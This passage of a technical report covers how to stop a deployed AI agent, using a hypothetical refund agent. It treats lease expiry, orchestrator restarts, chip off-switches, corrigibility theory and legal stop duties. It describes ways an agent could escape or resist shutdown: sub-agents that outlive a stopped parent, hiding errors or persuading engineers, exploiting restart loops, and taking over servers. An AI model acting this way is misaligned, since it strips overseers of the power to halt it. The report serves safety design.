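| Lease | Last new payment request after refusal | Refunds requested by then | All activity over after | Longest outage that every replica survives |
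|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 16 seconds | About 3 | 5 min 16 s | 10 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 61 seconds | About 10 | 6 min 1 s | 40 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 10 min 1 s | About 100 | 15 min 1 s | 6 min 40 s |
| 1 hour | 1 h 1 s | About 600 | 1 h 5 min 1 s | 40 minutes |

Shortening the lease from an hour to ten minutes prevents about 500 refunds. Shortening it from 60 seconds to 15 prevents about seven more, but then an outage of only 11 seconds could interrupt the service. A lease of one to a few minutes seems reasonable, depending on how quickly the retailer can restart its issuer.

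Renewals are unlikely to add enough traffic to matter, since ten replicas with 60-second leases send only 30 renewals a minute. Gray and Cheriton estimated that even with ten-second leases, a file server's total load would be within 5 percent of its load with leases that never expire.

The retailer can also make riskier permissions expire sooner. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* allows up to 60 minutes for permission to read data and 20 minutes for permission to change it. If the refund agent's permission to look up orders lasted an hour and its permission to make payments lasted only a minute, it could keep answering customers' questions through a short outage.

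A backup issuer would prevent some false stops, but it must receive every refusal, or it will keep renewing leases that the main issuer has refused to renew. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by several routes and allowing a grace period when they are late. However, the grace period also gives an agent more time to act after the operator has moved to stop it.

Engineers could also mistake a deliberate refusal for an outage and try to fix it, so the issuer should record who refused the renewal and why. The agent's identity should outlast its permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours a stable identity record combined with short-lived, narrow permissions. It distinguishes suspended agents from retired ones, with records of both kept for later audits.

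### Who renews the lease

Nobody can renew ten leases by hand every 20 seconds, so software has to do it. The orchestrator already tracks the replicas, so it could renew their leases. But if it renews the lease of every program it is running, that includes replicas it has just restarted, copies the autoscaler has added, and deployments everyone has forgotten. The lease then shows only that the program is running. It still limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it no longer stops a misbehaving agent.

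Dead-man's switches on trains can fail in a similar way. In 2003, a driver near Waterfall, Australia, had a heart attack at the controls. The weight of the unconscious driver's legs could hold the pedal down, and the brakes did not stop the train. It derailed, killing seven people, including the driver. To guard against this, drivers of German trains must briefly release the pedal about every 30 seconds.

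Deochake's heartbeats have the same weakness if an orchestrator manages the parent agent. Suppose an engineer kills the parent to cut off its sub-agents, but Kubernetes restarts the parent. If the new process can use the old signing key, the heartbeats resume and the sub-agents regain their access.

Automatic renewal is safe only if it depends on an approval that neither the agent nor the orchestrator can create. For example, the retailer could have a supervisor approve the refund agent at the start of each eight-hour shift. The issuer would then renew the 60-second leases automatically, but only during an approved shift and while the day's refunds stayed under a limit. If the supervisor withdrew the approval, the agent's activity would end within 361 seconds. If no supervisor turned up to approve the next shift, the agent would stop soon after the current shift ended. OpenAI's planned system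 would similarly end a test if nobody answered a page, but only after an alert.

More frequent approvals would shorten the time an unattended agent could run. But a supervisor who had to approve the agent every ten minutes would probably start approving it without checking what it was doing.

### Licences for chips

A lease on the payment service doesn't stop a copy that runs its own model on someone else's machine and doesn't need that service. Such a copy still needs powerful chips, and several proposals would make the chips depend on renewed permission.

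In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposes licences for data-centre AI chips. A security module would block a chip unless it had an up-to-date key from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS considers enforcing export controls the most promising early use. Stopping a rogue agent would be harder because the licence covers a chip, not a program. The regulator would have to know which chips the agent was using, or stop many others along with them.

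Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a more tamper-resistant version, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. They act as dead-man's switches because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
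2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its small part of the chip's work, such as routing data, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

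Restarting the chip doesn't bypass the switch, because the allowance returns to zero. But the switch would act slowly, because Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't disable legitimate chips. The allowance also counts operations, not time, so a chip that is powered on but idle could keep its permission for longer. The switch would be too slow to stop an agent that issued wrong refunds for an hour, but it might eventually stop a copy that had been running for weeks on a hidden machine.

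### What exists and what is only proposed

Some of the components are already on sale. CNAS points to iPhones, whose chips prevent users from installing unauthorised applications, and says some commercial hardware already uses operating licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has built-in cryptographic keys and checks that its firmware is genuine. Ansari also describes a RAND proposal under which a chip would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expired. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls access to processor features.

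A complete off-switch for AI chips is still only a proposal. Ansari rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and classes off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences as plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari gives a lower rating, "speculative", to a system in which several parties must approve a training run. In 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites an estimate that widespread deployment would take about another four years.

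Older chips would remain a gap throughout that time. CNAS suggests adding an early form of licence to exported chips through a firmware update, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that this works only on chips that already have suitable firmware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. An agent looking for somewhere to run could use these chips.

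### Who holds the signing key

The person trying to defeat a chip licence may own the chip, a security problem that cloud leases mostly avoid. Petrie proposes putting redundant blocks on each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits those blocks control, and then repeat this for every chip. The design is meant to protect large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, so it could succeed even if a well-equipped laboratory unlocked a few.

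Ansari doubts that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for defences against physical attacks. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the transistors on an H100. Blocks four times as large would use only 2 percent, so chip space is probably not the main drawback. Chip companies would have to redesign their products, and a flaw in the blocks could disable chips in legitimate use. Operators of isolated data centres might also object to a chip that must send out about 10 kilobytes of data to obtain its licences.

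The signing keys are another target. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to act together to use a key. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists, as an open research question, the risk that a misaligned AI might gain control of an off-switch and use it to shut down other AI systems.

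Even if the keys are secure, their legitimate holder has a great deal of power. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes licences with a computing budget and an expiry date, places governance authority in the signing key. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets a few chip-producing countries disable other countries' hardware, and warns that oppressive governments or established AI companies could abuse it.

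One proposed remedy is to require approval from every government in a group, or from a majority of them. Because a chip stops when approval is missing, requiring every signature would let any one government shut down all the chips by withholding its own. Under majority rule no single government could do that, but a majority could refuse to license the chips of a country it opposed.

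## What corrigibility arguments require of infrastructure

Leases and kill switches should work whether or not the agent accepts being stopped. Researchers who study corrigibility instead ask how to build an agent that accepts correction and has no reason to undermine it. They often assume that the off switch works, which is risky on a cloud system that automatically restarts stopped processes.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions. A corrigible agent:

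- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or changes itself

Under the last condition, an agent may create other agents only if those are corrigible too.

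Soares and colleagues had much more capable systems in mind than the AI of 2015. With the software of the time, they wrote, people who found a bug could simply stop the system and change it. But a ReplicaSet can bring back the refund agent even if its model would never resist shutdown.

### Turning the conditions into tests

The paper by Soares and colleagues describes how an agent should reason and sets no requirements for cloud systems. The requirements and tests in the table are therefore this report's own adaptation of the paper's arguments to the refund agent. The requirement for sub-agents is the closest to the paper, which says that an agent writing control software for construction machinery should make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button.

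| Condition on the agent | Requirement for the infrastructure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | When the agent complies, it stays down | Have every replica exit cleanly, then watch for new replicas and payments for a day |
| Don't deceive | Operators can check the agent's reports against records it can't edit | Compare its account of a practice run with the payment provider's log |
| Keep the shutdown mechanism in repair | Someone learns of a broken switch before needing it | Disable one switch in secret and time how long the alert takes |
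| Preserve shutdown in subsystems | No sub-agent can start unless the operator has a way to stop it | Start a parcel tracker, let its parent close, order a stop, and see whether the tracker can still pay |

The repair condition can undermine itself, because the access an agent needs to repair its off switch also lets it break the switch. Soares and colleagues accept notifying people of the fault as a minimum, which is safer for the refund agent. Every hour, each replica could attempt a one-cent payment with an expired lease and alert the night engineer if the payment service accepts it. Without such a check, the service might stop checking leases without anyone noticing, since every genuine refund would still go through.

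Sub-agents need an equally concrete rule. *Human Control* (2023), a formal study of shutdown, counts a system as shut down only when its sub-agents have also stopped. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes the condition that the agent's behaviour must not change the predicted probability of a successful shutdown, which an operator could adapt into a measurement. Suppose 19 of the retailer's 20 practice stops succeed before it lets the agent create scheduled jobs, and only 12 of 20 succeed afterwards. The agent has probably become harder to stop, whatever its intentions.

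### Why an agent might neglect its own off switch

Soares and colleagues tried to write these conditions into an agent's goals and did not find a way to satisfy them all. Their model agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, where a utility function gives each outcome a number. One function, U_N, covers its normal task, and another, U_S, applies once someone presses the shutdown button.

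Suppose the task is worth 10 to the agent. If shutting down is worth 3, the agent gains by preventing a press. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by provoking one, perhaps by doing something harmful. A technique called utility indifference, which builds on work by their co-author Armstrong, removes both incentives by adding a correction to the shutdown case for each action the agent considers:

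correction = expected U_N if nobody presses the button − expected U_S if someone does

The agent then expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. Unfortunately, it also won't give up anything to keep the button working. In the construction example, the agent would not accept any inconvenience to make the machines respond to a shutdown command.

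A refund agent with this design would likewise skip adding a stop check to each parcel tracker if doing so took a second of extra work. The retailer could then have hundreds of trackers that keep running after a stop command. The software that launches the trackers would have to add the check, because the agent would have no reason to.

The correction can also give the agent a reason to make sure its button is pressed after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the outcome is worth 10 or nothing to the agent. Watching the toss is worth 5. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button after every bad toss, it calculates a value of 10, because the button stays unpressed only after a good toss and the correction makes the pressed case worth just as much. Keeping the agent away from its button doesn't fully solve this, since it could commit to doing something destructive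 after every bad toss so that people press the button for it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with an incentive to keep its off switch. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or press the off switch.

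Suppose the refund agent is considering a batch of payments. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the batch is correct, which would be worth +10 to the retailer, and a 0.4 probability that it is wrong, which would be worth −20. A supervisor knows whether the batch is correct.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to the supervisor is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

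Deferring to the supervisor is best because the supervisor blocks an action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the supervisor is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could either help or do harm.

An agent has less reason to let a person switch it off if the person makes mistakes or the agent is too sure of what the person wants. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulated 1,000 decisions involving a fallible person in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. An agent that relied on a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred to the person, while agents that kept track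 of their uncertainty sometimes did.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a more basic objection. If designers give the agent a faulty model of what people might want, it may ignore a shutdown command. A shutdown button is for cases where every other assurance has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the designers having gotten the agent's goals right.

### When a restart undoes the supervisor's decision

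In the original game, pressing the switch always works. As an illustration that is not in the paper, suppose that a restart undoes the supervisor's stop with probability r, and the restarted agent then pays the batch. Deferring is now worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × r × (−20) = 6 − 8r

At r = 0.5, deferring is worth only 2. Above r = 0.75, its value is negative, so the agent does better by switching itself off. At r = 1, the supervisor's decision has no effect, and deferring is worth −2, the same as acting without asking.

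The threshold of 0.75 applies only if restarts undo the supervisor's stop but not the agent's own exit. This is true of systemd's "on-failure" setting but not of Kubernetes's "Always" policy. If a restart undoes the agent's own exit with the same probability r, switching off is worth −2r, and deferring is worth more whenever r is below 1. But both options are bad when r is close to 1. At r = 0.9, deferring is worth −1.2 and switching off −1.8.

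An unreliable stop can also give a well-meaning agent a reason to bypass the supervisor. Suppose the batch is correct with probability 0.8, so that acting without asking is worth 4, and that asking subtracts 2 because customers have to wait. Deferring is then worth 6 − 4r, where r is the probability that a stop fails, so acting without asking is better once r exceeds 0.5.

Language models don't necessarily weigh their options like this, and a restart the agent doesn't know about wouldn't affect its choice. The retailer can still estimate r from its practice stops. If the agent pays again after 3 of 20 stops, r is about 0.15, and deferring in the first example is worth 4.8 instead of 6.

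### What agents learn from interruptions

An agent that learns while it works can also learn to avoid being interrupted. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to favour the actions that earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay indoors even though carrying boxes is the more important job.

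"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. The paper's method temporarily overrides the agent's choice of action, so that the interruption doesn't look like part of the task. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard rule, values an action by its reward plus the value of the best next action, and a forced stop doesn't change which next action is best. Sarsa, a related rule, uses the next action the agent actually takes, even if it was forced, so it learns from the interruptions unless someone modifies it.

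The mathematical guarantee requires the agent to keep exploring every option, so it must ignore some button presses, though fewer over time. Under one of the paper's schedules, it could ignore up to about 14 percent of presses after 1,000 steps and 7 percent after a million. That may be tolerable for a robot in the rain, but the retailer couldn't accept it in an emergency stop for payments.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at once. In its example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car, which nobody has ever interrupted, therefore learns to prevent Adam's interruptions by following too closely.

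El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents which observe one another's actions can avoid this problem with a suitable learning rule. Agents that see only their own actions each need a signal at every step showing whether any agent was interrupted, so that they can exclude the interrupted steps from their learning.

This matters for the refund agent if the retailer later trains a model on the agent's logs. If the training counts every stopped run as a failure, the model may learn to avoid whatever tends to come before a stop, such as telling an engineer about a doubtful refund. The logs for all ten replicas therefore need to distinguish an operator's stop from a crash. Exit codes don't record why a run stopped, so the system that carries out the stop has to record the reason.

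Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs can also bias what the model learns. If engineers stop a run only after seeing a wrong payment, the remaining runs contain few wrong payments, so the action that led to them looks safe. The proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues avoids this problem because their interruptions change which action an agent takes and don't depend on the action's outcome.

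Delivering an interruption signal to every agent is a substantial task in itself when there are ten replicas and an unknown number of parcel trackers. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge", which is reasonable for one robot with a power button.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of an agent that knows it will be interrupted at a set time, such as 2 a.m. every night. Such an agent should accept the interruption and prepare its unfinished work for it. Kubernetes normally gives brief notice before a shutdown, which similarly allows time to prepare.

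### A stop command that outranks the task

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) generalises the difficulty. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, Thornley proves two results within standard decision theory. The first is that an agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. The second is that an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. Thornley also observes that an agent may accept a worse outcome now to manipulate the button later, so good behaviour in the short term is limited evidence of how it will behave later.

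A useful refund agent could come to prefer continuing to work over stopping when told to. Suppose it values each completed refund at 1 and obeying a stop command at 100. It obeys when 50 requests are waiting, but with 200 it gains more by carrying on. A larger bonus for obeying only raises the number of requests at which this happens. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good, so the agent would have no reason to prefer a correct refund to a wrong one.

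Benavoli and colleagues solve this by ranking obedience above the task instead of adding the two together. The agent first compares its options by whether they follow the current command, and compares them by their refunds only if they tie. However long the queue is, the agent then has no reason to ignore a stop or to cause one that nobody has ordered.

Examples used to teach an agent this ranking must record whether the operator had ordered a stop. Otherwise, the agent learns a fixed preference for running or for shutting down, whichever was more common in the examples. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the ranking in but leave how to do so to future work. Their requirements also don't cover sub-agents. A top-ranked rule to remain stoppable might fill that gap, but Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else could waste resources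 checking it repeatedly.

The ranking also depends on what happens after the agent obeys. If someone switches off an aircraft's autopilot, a qualified pilot can take over. When no qualified person is available, Benavoli and colleagues say designers need only ensure that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

Shutting down an agent safely in the middle of a task can take a lot of work. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown command halfway through constructing a building. Halting the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down the unfinished structure would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. The refund agent is simpler to shut down, but the retailer still needs a queue that holds requests without processing them, a record of who has posted goods back, and staff who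 can pay those customers by hand.

### An agent whose main goal is to be off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the main goal of shutting itself down, with useful work as its second choice. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which restrict what it can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to escape it. A simple shutdown button sits between the two. The AI does its work until it becomes dangerously capable, at which point it can reach the button and switches itself off.

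For example, the designers could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down after a single visit, and tell the AI about the page. If the AI gained unrestricted internet access, its best move would be to visit the page.

Conitzer argues that the shutdown button has to work, because otherwise the AI may gather resources to press it repeatedly or to make sure the press succeeded. An ordinary Kubernetes deployment would cause this failure, because the kubelet would restart the AI after each press. Conitzer doesn't discuss orchestrators, but by the same reasoning the AI would then have a motive to attack the orchestrator, since only the control loop would be keeping it running. Such an AI therefore needs a restart policy of "Never" and no controller that replaces it.

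Conitzer also sketches a proof that this design would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI. It makes four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to reach the button.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger.
3. That AI presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger ones.

An automatic restart could undermine the fourth assumption without anyone deciding to take a risk. If an AI shuts itself down, the orchestrator may replace it before anyone learns that the safety valve has worked. The shutdown should alert a person, and a restart should need that person's approval.

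People might still approve it too readily. Conitzer worries that developers would keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get more work out of the AI, which would defeat the purpose. People could also come to depend on an AI that works for years and then finds a way to switch itself off.

### Willing agents and stoppable systems

*Human Control* distinguishes the agent's decision to obey from the system's actual shutdown. Either can happen without the other, as in the refund agent example.

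| | The operator can halt the system | The operator can't halt the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is willing to stop** | The replicas exit and stay down, and the parcel trackers lose access to payments | The replicas exit and the kubelet restarts them, while the trackers keep paying |
| **The agent is unwilling to stop** | The agent keeps trying, and the payment provider refuses every request | The agent keeps paying, and may take steps to protect itself |

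Suppose the refund agent's model accepts every stop request it receives. When an engineer tells the ten replicas to stop, they exit, but the kubelet starts new processes that have no record of the request. The agent would restart each time the engineer repeated the request, even though it never refused. The parcel trackers would also stop if told to, but they keep running because nobody has told them.

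Suppose the retailer unknowingly switches to a model that would sabotage any shutdown it could. The model's only tools look up orders and request refunds through a gateway. When an engineer blocks the agent's access to the gateway, the model may object, make false promises or try another refund, but it cannot pay anyone.

Some theoretical work on corrigibility makes its dependence on infrastructure explicit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a corrigible system as one that won't work against its operators when safe shutdown procedures are already designed and ready. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists successful shutdown as a separate requirement, and says that meeting it takes physical design measures as well as the right incentives. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) models shutdown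 as a state that the agent can't leave. A process exit doesn't fit that model under a restart policy of "Always", because the process is started again.

### Can external control replace a willing agent?

One objection is that corrigibility is a disposition, which infrastructure cannot supply. If a retailer closes its payment gateway, for example, its model does not become more disposed to stop. Soares and colleagues also warn against building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compare this to a toaster that burns bread, where the designer should fix the heating coil rather than add a refrigerating element to compete with it.

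The retailer's immediate need is to end the payments, and an external stop can do this without the agent's cooperation, even though the objection is right about the meaning of the word. Lee and colleagues point out that in industry, the ability to halt a machine is built into its surroundings rather than the process being halted, as with emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor.

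External stops are also easier to test. The retailer can close its payment gateway on a quiet evening and check whether refunds stop. It can test a model's disposition only in a sample of situations, and the results may not carry over to new ones, such as the unverified stop requests that Biyani and colleagues tested. Even a corrigible disposition would not guarantee that an agent is beneficial, since *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people do not imply each other.

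The case for relying on external stops weakens as agents become more capable. Perez compares AI agents with escalators, process plants and railways, and finds that only agents could act strategically against an attempt to stop them. A stop is independent of the agent's cooperation only while the agent can't alter any system the stop relies on. The retailer's stops rely on the payment gateway, the orchestrator, the deployment repository, the login service and the logs. A refund agent with two tools can't change any of these. A coding agent that maintains the repository can change at least that one, so some ways of stopping it already depend on the agent not altering the files they use.

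A more capable agent may also find routes that aren't on the list, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over the package server. Soares and colleagues object to running an agent that searches for such routes, even if its designers expect the search to fail.

An agent can also prevent a shutdown without touching the switch, because a person first has to decide to use it. If the agent hides its wrong refunds, or persuades the night engineer that they are correct, it can keep running even though the switch works. Conitzer notes that a sandbox is only as strong as the channel through which people talk to the AI, because the AI could convince someone to change the sandbox. Tighter permissions do little to prevent such concealment or persuasion, and they can't recall a copy that is already running elsewhere on its own model.

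In these cases a willing agent provides what infrastructure can't. It doesn't look for ways around the controls, it reports a broken switch, and it can tell engineers about sub-agents they haven't found. The retailer may never need to rely on this, because it can keep the refund agent's permissions narrow without losing much. An agent that manages a company's servers is harder to control from outside, because its job requires access to some of the systems that would have to stop it.

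## The harm a stop can do and who may order one

Cloud systems restart software automatically because most processes that stop do so by accident. Suppose each of the retailer's ten replicas crashes once a week, and an engineer has to halt the agent for misbehaving once a year. The orchestrator then makes about 520 restarts a year that allow customers' refunds to continue, and a handful that interfere with the engineer's halt. If the retailer switched off automatic restarts to make that halt easier, someone would have to restart ten crashed replicas a week by hand.

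People rely on the agent's work, so stopping it harms them even when the stop is right.

### What an abrupt halt can break

To process a refund, the agent pays the customer, records the payment against the order, and tells the warehouse to put the goods back on sale. If an engineer kills a replica after the first step, the customer has the money but the order still looks unpaid. If each replica spends six seconds of every minute between paying and recording the payment, killing all ten at once will leave one refund half finished, on average. A single database can automatically undo an unfinished set of steps, but not when the steps are spread across a payment company, a warehouse and an email service. Restarts often exist to finish such work, so if the engineer blocks them, a person has to finish it.

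Other services may also depend on the agent. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) warns that a forced shutdown of widely used models could disrupt businesses around the world, and advises them to plan for one. Perez gives the hypothetical example of an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and the water supply takes days to recover. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments.

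An abrupt halt can also destroy evidence in a process's memory or logs. Without that evidence, the retailer may not be able to tell whether the model, its instructions or a customer's message caused the wrong refunds. It would then have to keep the agent down longer or restart it without knowing what to fix.

Stopping some systems makes them more dangerous. In July 2013, a railway engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Too few hand brakes were set to hold the train by themselves, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

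An engineer should likewise check what an agent is preventing before stopping it. Suppose the retailer's website automatically approves any refund request that the agent hasn't answered within a day. If the agent stayed stopped for a day, the website would approve all 200 requests in the queue, including the fraudulent ones.

### The escalator, the process plant and the railway

Perez compares AI agents with three older technologies to show that the right way to stop a machine depends on the machine. The simplest is an escalator, where anyone can see the danger, stopping is usually safe, and anyone present may press the button. Even so, people often don't press it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons.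 When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence, but they suggest that people need to know they are allowed to use a stop.

A process plant, such as a refinery, holds materials under heat and pressure. Cutting the power at the wrong moment could cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Leaving shutdowns to these operators can mean that the person who notices a danger lacks the authority to act on it. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. The retailer could similarly let its customer service staff recommend a shutdown and its night engineer order one.

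On a railway, halting one train endangers the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On current trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, because the next platform may be a safer place to stop. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them so, and after seeing little response, about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

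These cases suggest that an engineer can stop an agent at once if its unfinished work is harmless and nothing else depends on it, as with an agent that only drafts text. If stopping the agent would leave something half done or unguarded, the engineer should shut it down in a set order. If other services act on the agent's output, their operators need to know about the stop. The refund agent needs both an immediate stop and an ordered one. Refusing its payments only delays refunds, so the retailer could let anyone on duty do that immediately, while an engineer handles the replicas, parcel trackers and queue in order.

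### Weighing a false stop against a late one

Suppose an alert suggests that the refund agent is paying the wrong customers, and an investigation will take 30 minutes. If the alert is right, the ten replicas lose 40 dollars each every minute, so waiting costs 12,000 dollars. If it is wrong, halting the agent delays 300 refunds for no reason, which the retailer estimates will cost 1,200 dollars in complaints and staff time. With p as the probability that the alert is right, stopping first is cheaper when:

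p × 12,000 > (1 − p) × 1,200

This is true whenever p is above about 9 percent, so the engineer should stop the agent even if the alert is probably false. For an agent that dispatches ambulances, a false stop might do as much harm as a late one. The threshold would then be 50 percent, and the operator would need better evidence before stopping the agent.

The retailer can also make a false stop less harmful by letting the agent keep answering questions while its payments are on hold. Perez suggests that the law require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, for actions dangerous enough to justify one. If the payment provider held every refund for 30 minutes, the engineer could finish the investigation and still cancel everything the agent had issued since the alert.

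This calculation leaves out the risk that staff begin to ignore stops when false ones are frequent. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. But making a stop harder to find in order to prevent misuse is risky. Washington's transit authority used to leave its escalator stop buttons unmarked for fear of pranksters, and put up signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London's railways keep their alarms easy to reach and fine people who misuse them. For an agent, the equivalent is to let many people stop it and to review each stop afterwards.

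### How an order about foreign users cut off everyone

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. Three days later, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models by any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

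The government has not published the directive, so Perez's account relies on Anthropic's statements and press reports. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It trained a classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

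It is hard to judge whether the stop was justified without the government's evidence, but the stop was clearly much broader than the order. American users, whom the order didn't concern, lost access for up to 19 days, as did organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence. An operator can cut off one group of users without affecting others only if its systems can tell them apart.

The withdrawal also shows the value of failover. A company whose agent could switch to another developer's model could have kept working through those weeks.

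### Stop duties in force

Of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey, seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one gives seven of 28, still a small share. Perez doesn't claim the list is complete.

Only three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, one of two Korean laws, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The others deal with a service or its use. California's AI Transparency Act, for instance, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. No instrument in force names the servers a deployed system runs on, the chips inside them or their power supply.

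Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to let its human overseer interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26(5), if the organisation using the system (the deployer) has reason to think that using it as the provider instructs may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so a refund agent would probably fall outside both duties.

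Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to delay those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under the new dates, neither duty applies yet.

No public authority can use the Article 14 stop button. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. The Act sets out who must notify whom after a problem but, as Perez observes, doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

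Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization grants a more direct power. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to carry out an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could receive a request it has no means of carrying out. A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation. The newer law also supports research into how to implement emergency shutdown.

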